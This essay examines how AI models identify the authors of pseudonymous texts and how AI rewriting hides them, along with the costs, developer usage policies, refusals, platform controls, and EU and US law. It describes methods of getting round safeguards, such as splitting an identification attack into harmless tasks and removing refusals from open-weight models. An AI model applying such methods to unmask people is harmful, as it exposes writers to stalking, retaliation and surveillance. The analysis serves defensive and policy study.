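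Hardly anyone on a forum will punish quietreed for sounding like a chatbot, but an AI-generated label may be more useful to an investigator there than in a journal. About half of the journal reviews had that label, so one more would not stand out, whereas Pangram gave it to only 28 of the 1,258 Reddit comments in the study. If all of oldbellows's posts read like a chatbot's and few others on the folk music site do, an investigator who notices a second such account in the same small circle of accordion players has a new reason to compare the two.

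## Which side gains more as models improve?

Most results so far describe particular models at one moment. Offense–defense theory predicts that if both sides keep getting better models, it will become easier for a while, and then harder, to identify who wrote a new text. Testing this requires evidence of how each side's success changes as models improve, and researchers have gathered much more of it for the side trying to identify authors.

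### Two models, 48 days apart

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. Desai and colleagues gave both models the same single texts and asked who had written them. They also tested two Google models released four weeks apart, Gemini 4 Argon and the more expensive Gemini 4 Carbon.

| Share of texts whose author the model named | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon |
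| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICML 2020 reviews | 48.8% | 55.5% | 37.7% | not tested |
| Reviews contributed by six researchers | 41.2% | 56.0% | 40.7% | 40.3% |
| Published journal reviews | 15.2% | 21.4% | 16.9% | 18.8% |
| NLP papers | 34.7% | 46.2% | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 19.9% | 32.0% | 18.7% | 19.7% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 31.1% | 10.0% | 12.0% |

On Reddit, Fable identified the user behind 31% of comments and Opus identified 17%, a difference of about 180 comments, even though the writers had done nothing differently.

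Fable ran at a higher default reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, but this explains little of the gap. In a smaller Reddit sample, raising Opus to Fable's setting added only half a percentage point on accounts that Opus was at least slightly familiar with. Some of the public texts might also have been in Fable's training data, but the ICML reviews can't have been, and Fable still beat Opus on them by about seven points.

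The results for the Google models suggest that not every new model brings such a jump. Carbon was nine points better than Argon at judging whether a person or an AI had come up with a text's ideas. But at naming people, it was two points better on Reddit comments and journal reviews and about the same on the rest.

Desai and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match) between 61 models' accuracy at detecting AI writing and AI ideas and an index of their general capability. But a model can be good at detection and poor at naming people. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly as accurate as Fable at judging who wrote the prose (93% compared with 94%), but it named only 5% of the Reddit users. Only six models took the test of naming people, and all were released between September and November 2026, so the results can't establish a trend.

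### More reasoning on the same text

The identifying side can also get more out of a model it already has by raising its reasoning effort. Desai and colleagues tested this on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts, grouped by each model's self-reported familiarity with the username.

| Familiarity with the account | Fable 5.2, lowest effort | Fable 5.2, highest effort | Opus 5.5, lowest effort | Opus 5.5, highest effort |
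| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar | 0.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| A little familiar | 8.0% | 38.2% | 11.2% | 33.6% |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7% | 84.9% | 61.0% | 76.0% |
| Very familiar | 88.1% | 89.0% | 76.0% | 87.8% |

Both models gained most on accounts they knew only a little about. On accounts it knew very well, Fable was already right almost nine times in ten, so it had little room to improve, while Opus still improved by 12 points. Fable's "a little familiar" group contained only 19 accounts, so its 38% is a rough figure. Most of that gain came at the highest setting, which the researchers did not use for their main results, so Fable can probably do better than its 31% on Reddit.

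Lermen and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5.2 as it checked proposed matches between LinkedIn profiles and Hacker News accounts. High effort raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%. Recall at 90% precision barely changed, at 55.0% with low effort and 54.2% with high. The extra reasoning mostly helped the system tell its very reliable matches from its fairly reliable ones.

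High effort helped more broadly when there was less information to match on. In the test that matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, it raised recall from 5.2% to 8.5% at 90% precision and from 1.4% to 2.8% at 99%.

The concealing side's nearest equivalent is running more rounds of guessing and rewriting. In Staab and colleagues' loop, the fourth and fifth rounds together lowered the attacker's accuracy by less than four points and lost some of the text's meaning.

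### What a name costs

Lermen and colleagues' web-searching agent cost $1 to $4 per profile and correctly named 226 of 338 people, so each correct name cost about $1.50 to $6. Those people were easier to find than most. If the agent could find only one in twenty careful people, a correct name would cost $20 to $80, which is still a small sum for someone with a grudge.

Naming the author of a single text is cheaper. Desai and colleagues give prices for the similar task of judging whether an AI wrote a document. Fable cost about 20 cents per document, Opus about five and Argon about one. Prices are also falling as accuracy rises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, cost $18 per thousand documents and judged the prose correctly 75% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol, released nine months later, cost $12.50 and was right 93% of the time.

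Protection costs little too. The guessing and rewriting loop cost less than 3.5 cents per comment per round with GPT-4. If quietreed posts 300 times a year and uses three rounds each time, she pays about $31, or almost nothing if she runs a small model at home. An investigator pays a few dollars once to examine everything she has written. Checking every rewrite for mistakes is a bigger burden for her than the money.

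A further fall in prices would help the identifying side more, because money was much of what stopped strangers from investigating quietreed, whereas it never stopped her from rewriting her posts. At $4 each, a million accounts would cost $4 million to investigate, which a government could afford but a small harassment group could not. A tenfold fall in price would cut that to $400,000, while quietreed would save less than $30 a year.

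### Do stronger rewriters hide people better?

Duan and colleagues ran their anonymization procedure with three models doing the rewriting. One was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which has 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The other two were small enough to run on a home computer. The DeepSeek model then tried to infer personal facts from every version.

| Rewriter | Invented conversations: facts inferred | Invented conversations: meaning preserved (1–10) | Health posts: facts inferred | Health posts: meaning preserved (1–10) |
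| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.4% | 10.0 | 49.4% | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (685 billion) | 20.9% | 7.8 | 14.3% | 7.6 |
| Llama3-8B (8 billion) | 21.3% | 7.1 | 11.4% | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion) | 25.3% | 7.8 | 17.5% | 7.7 |

DeepSeek, the largest rewriter, has about 85 times as many parameters as Llama3-8B but hid no more facts overall. It preserved somewhat more meaning than Llama and about as much as Qwen. DeepSeek also attacked and graded its own rewrites in this comparison, which makes the results harder to interpret. But if a much stronger rewriter had a large advantage in hiding facts, some sign of it should have appeared.

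Tests of AURA, which protects interviews against web-searching agents, suggest the same. With the adaptive list of details to hide, three attackers made 10 identifications in total when GPT-4.1 rewrote the interviews and 11 when either of two open-weight Qwen models did. With the fixed list of eight facts, they made 32 identifications with GPT-4.1 but only 18 and 20 with the Qwen models.

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and the Qwen models from 2026, so this is not clearly a comparison between weaker and stronger rewriters. It does show how quickly open models can match a commercial one at this job. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* used an outside service to run the Qwen models, and a DeepSeek model with web search made their adaptive lists, so the whole procedure has not yet run on a private machine.

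Changing the list mattered more than changing the rewriter. The adaptive list comes from an agent's attempt to identify the person, so better identification can also improve protection. The concealing side could eventually catch up on new text this way, if it can use agents as good as its opponent's.

There is less evidence about disguising style. Desai and colleagues tested only one rewriter, Argon, against two identifiers, Opus and Argon itself. After the rewriting, Opus kept 62% of its correct answers on Reddit and Argon kept 69%. In theory, a rewriter should have an advantage against an identifier that detects the same features. Argon had no such advantage against itself, perhaps because it made each rewrite in a single pass without checking whether it could still name the author.

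### What runs on a home computer

The small models of Duan and colleagues and of Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh can already protect against attribute inference on ordinary hardware. The models that are best at naming authors from memory run only on their companies' servers. The one open-weight model that Desai and colleagues tested on this task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, named the reviewer for 5.4% of the ICML reviews, while Fable did so for 55.5%.

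DeepSeek's stated confidence was also unreliable. On the public texts, it was at least 25% for 72% of the answers, but only 7% of those answers were correct. If a user ignores Fable's doubtful answers, 87% of the rest are correct, but DeepSeek's stated confidence is almost no help in identifying its correct answers.

The gap between open and closed models is probably smaller than these figures suggest. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a cheap model, and it was the weakest of the four open-weight models that Desai and colleagues compared at detecting AI writing. GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model, did no better than DeepSeek on Reddit. An agent that can search the web also depends less on memory. In Wen and Li's tests, the open-weight model Kimi K3 identified the person in 97% of the unprotected interviews, though the set was limited to interviews where at least one system had already succeeded.

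*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why such a gap persists even as abilities spread. Better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of training a model to a given level. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Smaller developers can therefore reach a level that only the leaders could once afford, while the leaders use the same improvements to move ahead again.

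The leading companies' advantage shrinks on tasks where models can reach a perfect score. Fable already named the author of every story by writers with more than 10,000 Goodreads ratings, so later models can't improve on that and other developers will catch up. No model is close to reliably identifying people like quietreed, who have left few traces, so the leading companies will probably stay ahead at finding them.

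The detection results give a rough idea of the delay. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model tested, judged both prose and ideas correctly for 63% of documents in October 2026. GPT-5.2 had done so for 59% in December 2025. If open models were also about ten months behind at naming people, one as good as Fable would appear around September 2027. The delay could be longer, because naming obscure people depends on remembering rare facts, which small models do poorly. The delay could also end in a day if a leading company published its model's weights. Pilz and colleagues point out that nobody can undo such a release.

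While the gap lasts, it also limits what quietreed can test privately. She can rewrite a post on her own computer, but to find out whether the best identifier would still name her, she has to send the post to the company that runs it.

### Old text and new models

Quietreed can't recall copies of a published post or edit what a model has already learned about her. The model's developer could retrain it or make it refuse to answer, but if the weights are public, even the developer can't change other people's copies.

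Rewriting a post before publishing it helps, but the rewrite also has to withstand later models. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* warns that protection is hard to make future-proof, and Duan and colleagues say they can't guarantee their protection will hold against models with stronger reasoning or attackers who know more about the author.

The protection that rewriting gives could wear off quickly as models improve. Rewriting lowered Opus's accuracy on Reddit comments from 16.8% to 10.4%. Nobody has tested Fable on the rewritten comments, but if its advantage over Opus were proportionally the same as on the originals, it would correctly attribute about 19% of them, more than Opus did without rewriting. The benefit would then have disappeared within the 48 days between the two models' releases. Fable might do worse than this, because rewriting may have removed the clues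 that give it its advantage.

The concealing side gains something over time, because people change jobs, cities and hobbies, which makes old clues less useful. But this happens slowly. When Lermen and colleagues left a one-year gap between the two halves of each Reddit user's history, their best system still matched more than a third of users at 99% precision.

People also increasingly write with AI. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI produced 31% of the better-quality web text from August 2026. If other users of quietreed's forum start polishing their posts with AI, future models will learn less about how each of them writes. But polishing a post about a hospital pharmacy and an accordion doesn't remove those details.

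### The missing experiment

Garfinkel and Dafoe define OD-scaling by what happens when both sides invest more, but no published study has varied the strength of both sides over a wide range. Duan and colleagues varied the rewriter but mostly used one attacker. Wen and Li used many attackers against a few fixed defenses. AURA was tested against three attackers, but its rewriters were of similar strength. The jump from 17% to 31% on Reddit doesn't test the theory either, because the people who wrote the comments had no protection.

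The earlier invented example, a post with ten cues to its author's identity, shows what a full test would look like. The weak, medium and strong models notice 10%, 50% and 90% of the cues, respectively. The table gives the number of cues that the rewriter misses but the identifier finds.

| | Weak identifier | Medium identifier | Strong identifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak rewriter | 0.9 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
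| Medium rewriter | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Strong rewriter | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

When both sides have equally good models, the number rises from 0.9 to 2.5 and then falls back to 0.9 as both improve. A real experiment would show OD-scaling if the share of authors identified also rose and then fell as both sides moved to stronger models. Two generations aren't enough to show this, because a rise between them could be the first half of the curve or part of a rise that never ends. Even with four or five generations, a steady rise might mean only that the peak is still to come.

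The researchers could recruit volunteers who write under pseudonyms and agree to attempts to identify them. The volunteers would write new posts after the newest model in the test is released, so that the posts could not be in any model's training data. Four models from one company, released over two or three years, would each rewrite every post, using a loop that checks for remaining clues to the writer's identity. The same four models would then try to identify who wrote each version and each untouched post. Older models are still available. Desai and colleagues ran 72, going back to July 2024, in their work on detecting AI text.

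All the rewriters would have to preserve the same amount of meaning, because a rewriter that deletes most of a post will look very protective. Refusals would also have to be counted separately. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of anonymization tools, used the older GPT-4.1 as its attacker because GPT-5 often refused to guess personal attributes. Counting refusals as failures could make a newer model look like a weaker identifier, and the results could then seem to show the fall that the theory predicts.

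Distinguishing a success rate of 25% from one of 20% takes roughly 1,100 posts per pairing, or fewer if the analysis compares the same posts across pairings. If four identifiers each read the original posts and four sets of rewrites, they would make 22,000 attempts. These would cost about $4,400 at 20 cents each, or $22,000 to $88,000 with web-searching agents at $1 to $4 each. Rewriting the posts would cost extra. The study by Desai and colleagues cost an estimated $14,000, so cost need not prevent an experiment like this.

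A second version should also include each volunteer's old posts, unaltered. Suppose the share of people identified falls at high capability when only new posts are used, but keeps rising when old posts are included. OD-scaling would then be real, but it would mainly help people who start a new account and protect it from the first post onward.

The same results would also show how long protection lasts, because each rewritten post would be tested against later models as well as the one that rewrote it. For quietreed, who is deciding whether to publish something today, that duration matters more than whether the two sides are evenly matched when she posts.

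## How can a capability that serves both sides be governed?

An AI developer that wanted to protect people like quietreed might consider training its models never to guess who wrote a text or where the author lives. This would also weaken the tools that hide her, because Staab and colleagues found that an anonymizer protects people better when a model first guesses what the text reveals. For example, a model that doesn't connect golden owls with Leeds will leave the owls in quietreed's post.

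Computer security also has to govern capabilities that serve both sides. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cyberspace, and warns that limits on harmful uses can also slow defensive ones. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, argues that policy should push the balance toward defense, whatever the current balance is. That is good advice for computer networks, where people mostly agree on who the defender is, but a rule that helps everyone hide will help a propaganda office as well as a whistleblower. For contests over identity, it is more useful to ask whom each measure slows down and whom it leaves exposed.

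Developers may be able to remove part of the skill. Connecting the owls with Leeds takes general knowledge and careful reading, which a model needs for nearly everything else. To recognize quietreed's writing, though, a model needs to have learned her username together with her posts. If a developer stripped usernames from forum text before training, the model would still learn how people talk about accordions but would be less likely to learn which of them is quietreed. Desai and colleagues found a strong link between familiarity with a username and success at naming its owner, which suggests this would help. Stripping usernames would not stop an agent that reads her posts and searches the web, and it would not affect existing models.

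### What developers prohibit

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to "identify, unmask, or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity" in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. The ban depends on the user's purpose, so a stalker breaks the rule by asking who quietreed is, but a curious reader probably doesn't. The policy exempts journalism, content moderation and authorized security research, unless they serve one of the banned purposes.

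Motive seems to have mattered less in an older version of Anthropic's usage policy. *Updating our usage policy* describes a long-standing ban on gathering information about people in order to "track, target, or report on their identity". Read literally, the ban covers someone who looks up a name only to pass it on. The new wording may make little difference in practice, since "surveil" could be read broadly.

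OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, do not mention pseudonyms. They prohibit profiling people or distributing their private information without authorization, and the name behind a secret account presumably counts as private information. They also prohibit classifying individuals by inferring sensitive attributes. Taken literally, this could cover the guessing step of an anonymizer, even if quietreed runs it on her own post. OpenAI is unlikely to punish her, but a company selling anonymization software might want written confirmation that this use is allowed.

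| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the person behind an account | Banned if the aim is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm | No specific rule; bans on profiling and on distributing private information may apply |
| Police and intelligence work | Bans on tracking people and on suggesting whom to investigate; some governments may get tailored contracts | Requires OpenAI's review and approval |
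| Running fake accounts to mislead people | Banned | Banned as deceit, impersonation or election interference |
| Disguising one's own writing style | No specific rule | No specific rule |

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in November 2025, and found that their restrictions varied widely in strictness and specificity. It also found particular difficulties for security researchers and computational social scientists, who study identification in order to defend against it.

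Developers also publish system cards, which report the safety tests they ran on a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, describes extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Its table of contents lists tests on child safety, self-harm, election integrity and covert influence campaigns, but has no heading for identifying people. However, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions test conversations on a related subject, tracking and surveillance.

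Such conversations could show that a model is too willing to help a man follow his ex-wife, but they don't necessarily measure how often it can name the author of an unsigned text. Developers could report that rate for each new model, along with how often it refuses to answer. Outside researchers needed only access to the models to measure both.

### What refusals can stop

When Desai and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments (26%). Through the programming interface for developers, it gave no answer for 14 (1%). A likely reason is that a finished product adds its own instructions to the model. When Anthropic tested the model's predecessor in its chat app, the app's safety instructions improved how the model handled harmful requests.

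Even the higher refusal rate wouldn't stop a persistent person. If refusals were independent across comments, the model would have less than a 2% chance of refusing all three comments from the same user.

Few of the refusals through the API had much to do with privacy. Anthropic's filters blocked 24 of Fable's answers on the public texts, 20 of them about journal reviews that were already signed. The reviews came from fields outside AI, so safeguards meant for biology may have caused some of the blocks. In another 162 replies, the model either declined in writing or concluded that the author was "anonymous". Most cited a lack of evidence, and only 50 mentioned privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person.

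Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing. They note that the Claude Code result shows more refusals are already possible. More refusals would mainly slow people without technical skill, such as the jealous ex-partner who pastes quietreed's posts into a chatbot. That would help, because such people may know her well enough to need only a clue or two to identify her.

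More skilled people can split an attack into tasks that are harmless on their own, which is how Li got past the safeguards when attacking the interview transcripts. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can detect this kind of misuse, because their own system only summarizes, searches and ranks, as customers do all day for ordinary reasons. A provider might notice one account summarizing information about 5,000 strangers, but recruitment agencies do that too, and an attacker can use a different company for each step.

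Providers can also suspend accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but that total covers every kind of violation and does not show how many of those users were trying to identify someone.

Refusals also hurt people who are trying to stay anonymous. After rewriting a post, quietreed may want to ask the best available model who wrote it, but her request looks the same as a stalker's. She can explain that the post is hers, but a stalker can say the same, and Anthropic found the model behind Fable 5.1 somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it could not verify. As a compromise, the model could point out the passages that make an author recognizable without giving a name. Quietreed would get most of what she needs to edit the post, and a stalker would get only clues, though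 a clue like the golden owls is already useful.

Anthropic also lets vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for access with looser safeguards. A similar program could serve people who investigate trafficking or covert propaganda, while the model refused everyone else. The hard part would be deciding who qualifies. A police force in a country that jails bloggers would have genuine credentials, and checking them wouldn't reveal whom it plans to look for.

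All these measures work only on models that a company runs on its own servers. Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones at identifying authors, and anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals.

### What platforms and data holders can withhold

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how fast anyone can collect user data, detect automated scraping and restrict bulk exports. These measures work much better against mass surveillance than against a search for one person. Suppose a forum lets each visitor open 1,000 posts a day, and quietreed has written 600. A stalker can read all of them in a day. A million users as active as she is would have written 600 million posts, and one visitor would need more than 1,600 years to collect them. But someone with 10,000 fake accounts could do it in 60 days, so how well the limit works depends on how well the forum detects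 fake accounts.

Restricting access also hampers people who expose covert campaigns. In 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to trace how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. The EU's Digital Services Act tries to separate defenders from attackers by requiring very large platforms to give vetted researchers access to data for studying risks to society. The researchers must show that they can protect personal data. This is a sensible division, but the requirement does not cover small forums.

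A small forum's operator can also require a login or use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. Anthropic says its crawler follows those instructions and does not enter password-protected pages, so either step would make Quietreed's future posts less likely to end up in the training data of new Claude models. The operator can't control scrapers that ignore such requests, or copies that people have already made. A login would also keep out people who find the forum by searching for help with a leaking accordion, and those visitors are a large part of why people post there.

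Operators should also check what their own software reveals about users. Ederer and colleagues, cited by Lermen and colleagues, studied an anonymous forum about the economics job market. The way the forum generated usernames let them recover the internet addresses behind 66% of posts, no matter how carefully users wrote.

Organizations that publish collections of text have more control, because they can test the text before an irreversible release. Lermen and colleagues recommend doing this by having AI agents try to identify people in the collection. Their own agent cost $1 to $4 per person, so at that rate, testing all 1,250 of Anthropic's published interviews would have cost $1,250 to $5,000. The company could have used the results to decide which transcripts to rewrite, withhold or discuss again with the participants.

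A clean result would not guarantee safety, since a better model might identify someone a year later. The result also depends on the kind of text. Lermen and colleagues mention a study in which the best models of the time did well at identifying people from Wikipedia text but struggled with anonymized court decisions. If the collection is sensitive, its owner can keep it on a secure server and let approved researchers work with it there. This protects the participants better than a public release, but fewer people can use the data or check the findings.

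### Publishing attacks and distributing defenses

Researchers who show that identification works also show others how to do it. Lermen and colleagues described their attack only at a high level and withheld the agent, its instructions, the matching code and the processed data, which came from real people. They published the findings because the necessary models were already public and because users, platforms and providers could respond sooner if they knew.

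Desai and colleagues, by contrast, published their prompts but withheld the private reviews and every prediction about who wrote what. Publishing the prompts seems reasonable because anyone can ask a chatbot who wrote a text, so withholding the wording would have protected nobody. Withholding the matching system's code also seems reasonable because the system took substantial engineering to build. But this delays others less than it once did, since AI coding agents can now build a good deal of software from a general description.

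Withholding attack code also makes defenses harder to develop, because a protective tool is only as credible as the attacks used to test it. The AURA and GRASP teams each had to build or choose their own attackers. Researchers could share attack code privately with teams that develop anonymizers, but someone would again have to decide which teams should get it.

Governments could also fund and distribute protective tools. HIATUS, the US intelligence program on authorship, offers its free privacy systems only to federal agencies and their contractors, which leaves out a nurse reporting on a hospital or a dissident abroad. The US government set a broader precedent by helping to fund Tor, software that hides where internet users are connecting from, while its investigators have worked to identify criminals who use it.

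Propagandists would also benefit from free protective tools. But an office that runs forty accounts can already afford good rewriting software, while quietreed may not know it exists, so a public tool would help her more than the office. Small-time fraudsters, whose position is closer to hers, would benefit as much as she would.

The best place for such a tool might be the forum. Rewriting programs generally look at one post at a time, but the operator has everything that quietreed has posted there. Before she published a new post, the forum could warn her that it and a post from two years ago would together reveal her city. It could also let her delete the old post, which helps if nobody has copied it. The check would have to run on the forum's own machines, because otherwise the operator would be sending members' histories to an outside company.

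### When European law protects a pseudonym

The EU's main data protection law, the GDPR, applies to information about people who can be identified, directly or indirectly. To decide whether a person is identifiable, courts and regulators consider the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. Cheaper identification can therefore bring more text under the law. When it took a detective two days to find quietreed, a company that held copies of her posts could have argued that nobody was likely to try. That argument is weaker now that an agent can try for a few dollars.

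The EU Court of Justice considered pseudonymous text in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed some to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte might receive their data. A lower court sided with the SRB, and the EDPS appealed.

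The Court of Justice made three points:

- A comment that expresses its author's personal opinion is information about that author.
- Pseudonymous data isn't automatically personal data for everyone. If a recipient has no reasonable means of identifying the people, it may not be personal data in that recipient's hands.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the position of the organization that collects it, at the time of collection. The SRB therefore had to inform the commenters whatever Deloitte could or couldn't do.

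Quietreed's posts are clearly personal data for a forum operator that has her email address. Whether they are personal data for a company that buys a copy depends on what the company could reasonably find out. The case was about codes and who held the key to them. A company with a capable AI agent may be able to identify writers from the comments themselves, without a key. If so, replacing names with codes will exempt text from the law less often than the ruling might suggest.

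In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this idea into the GDPR. Under the proposal, information would not count as personal data for an organization merely because a later recipient could identify the person. A company with no means of identifying quietreed could treat her posts as non-personal data and pass them to one that could identify her. The recipient would have to follow the law, but she might never learn of the transfer. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the new definition, arguing that it would considerably narrow the concept of personal data.

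The GDPR allows identifying people if there is a legal ground, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own, and usually requires telling the person. An EU employer that used an AI agent to search thousands of anonymous accounts for one critic would struggle to meet either requirement, particularly for strangers whose accounts it mistakenly linked to its staff.

A jealous ex-partner may escape the law, because it exempts purely personal activities, but posting quietreed's name publicly online would not be exempt. The law is also hard to enforce against foreign companies. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American face-search company, €30.5 million for collecting photographs of faces from the web. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, disputed that the authority had any power over it.

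The EU's AI Act adds few limits on identifying authors from their text. It bans untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases and most live facial recognition by police in public places, but not naming the author of a document. Its rules on biometric systems cover behavioral as well as physical characteristics, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines on systems that infer emotions treat only typing rhythm, not the written text, as biometric data. By the same reasoning, the biometric rules would cover software that recognized quietreed by her typing rhythm but not software that recognized her by her writing style.

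Police systems can still fall under the Act's stricter requirements if they are meant to profile people during an investigation or judge the reliability of evidence. Developers of the most capable general models must also assess large-scale risks. Under the EU's code of practice, they must always consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but not mass identification.

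### What American law leaves open

The United States has no general federal privacy law. About twenty states have passed their own, and these mostly exempt information that people have made public themselves, which would include quietreed's posts. California is a partial exception. Its attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers have a right to know about the inferences a business draws to build a profile of them, even if the business started from public sources. But people are unlikely to ask for this information if they don't know that a profile exists.

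American courts protect anonymous speakers mainly when somebody asks for a court order to identify them. Machine Zone had to persuade judges that it had good reason to learn who wrote the Glassdoor review, and it failed. Many courts also require the company to try to notify the author and to show evidence for its claim. These protections depend on the website being the only one that can reveal the name. If a model had named the author from the review alone, Machine Zone would not have needed to ask Glassdoor or a judge. It could also have acted on a wrong name without anyone checking the evidence.

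Other laws apply to harm done after a person is identified. Stalking and threats are crimes, a worker who loses a job over a review may be able to sue, and some states have laws against doxxing. These laws can come too late for someone hiding from a violent partner.

One way to close part of the gap would be to require at least employers and other large organizations to show good reason before using AI to name an anonymous critic, as they would when requesting a court order, and to keep a record of the search. Enforcement would be difficult because the author can't see any trace of a search, but a company with lawyers has more to lose from breaking such a rule than an individual does.

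### The case for identifying people

Protection for anonymous writers also protects people who use anonymity to do harm. GSA lists malicious information campaigns, counterintelligence, human trafficking and online fraud as reasons intelligence and law enforcement agencies want HIATUS. Each has victims who would be safer if somebody could name the author of a text. Quietreed could become one if an anonymous account started threatening her. She would want to know whether it belonged to a stranger abroad or to her neighbor, and a model that refused all such questions would leave her less safe.

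Old posts have helped solve serious cases. In 2013 Gary Alford, a US tax investigator trying to find the operator of the online drug market Silk Road, searched the web for the earliest mentions of the site. He found that a user called "altoid" had promoted it in January 2011 and, in a later post, had given an email address containing the name Ross Ulbricht. The FBI arrested Ulbricht that October and seized his laptop, which held far stronger evidence. A jury convicted him in 2015, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025. Lermen and colleagues have automated a similar method, and an investigator who can apply it in minutes can help victims whose cases would never have justified weeks of searching.

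Such a match is a lead that investigators have to confirm by other means. This is easier when they start from a crime and a few suspects than when they search everyone. Suppose a system correctly flags 45% of traffickers' accounts and wrongly flags one innocent account in 1,000. If it searched 50 million accounts, 100 of which belonged to traffickers, it would find 45 of those and flag about 50,000 innocent people. If it were used only on 20 suspects against whom the police already had other evidence, it would most likely flag no innocent person. Requiring a warrant, or at least prior suspicion, would therefore make the results more accurate as well as protect privacy.

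Courts will also need error rates, because US federal judges consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether a jury may hear an expert's evidence. Nobody has measured how often identification systems name the wrong person when the real author is trying to hide, as is usual in criminal cases. The explanations that HIATUS requires would at least give a defense lawyer something to challenge.

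Investigators can often expose a covert campaign without naming anyone, by showing that the same few people write all the accounts. The platform can then remove the accounts, and the public can learn that the campaign was fake. Companies that offer models to such investigators could let them use the models to link accounts but not to name individuals. Linking can also do harm, since someone could use it to connect quietreed with oldbellows. Companies could sensibly allow it only when the accounts already show other signs of coordination, such as posting the same links within minutes of one another.

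### Government use and purchased data

Among those trying to identify anonymous people, governments have the most resources, and developers' rules apply to them only as far as their contracts provide. Anthropic reserves the right to adapt its restrictions for some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. It does enforce some limits, and in 2025 federal law enforcement agencies were unhappy with its ban on surveillance, according to a Semafor report relayed in KnowTechie's *Anthropic says no to AI surveillance in Trump’s America*.

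A larger dispute followed in early 2026. The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement that the law already lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but he warned that AI could assemble them into a picture of anybody's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

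The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it described as illegal. The disagreement was partly about what counts as surveillance. If the term covers only what the law forbids, then permission for all lawful purposes excludes it. Amodei was concerned about analysis that is legal because agencies have bought the data instead of seizing it. A panel that advised the Director of National Intelligence reported in 2022 that individuals can often be identified in purchased data that is supposedly anonymous.

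On February 27, the day after Amodei's statement, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes in company policies, expects the designation to restrict purchases of Anthropic's products for military supply chains or subject them to closer scrutiny. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March.

OpenAI had meanwhile reached its own agreement with the department. After criticism, it announced additional wording that prohibited deliberately tracking Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. Its current policies require approval for any national security use and prohibit mass domestic surveillance. Both companies opposed roughly the same thing, but OpenAI wrote limits into its contract while the other company refused one. The public can't easily check how either company's limits work inside classified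 systems.

The dispute also shows that one company's refusal can achieve little, since a government can turn to another supplier or run an open-weight model itself. A law would bind every agency, whichever model it used. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required law enforcement and intelligence agencies to get a court order before buying many kinds of personal records from data brokers. The Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended. The law would have done little to protect quietreed, because an agency can read her forum posts without buying anything.
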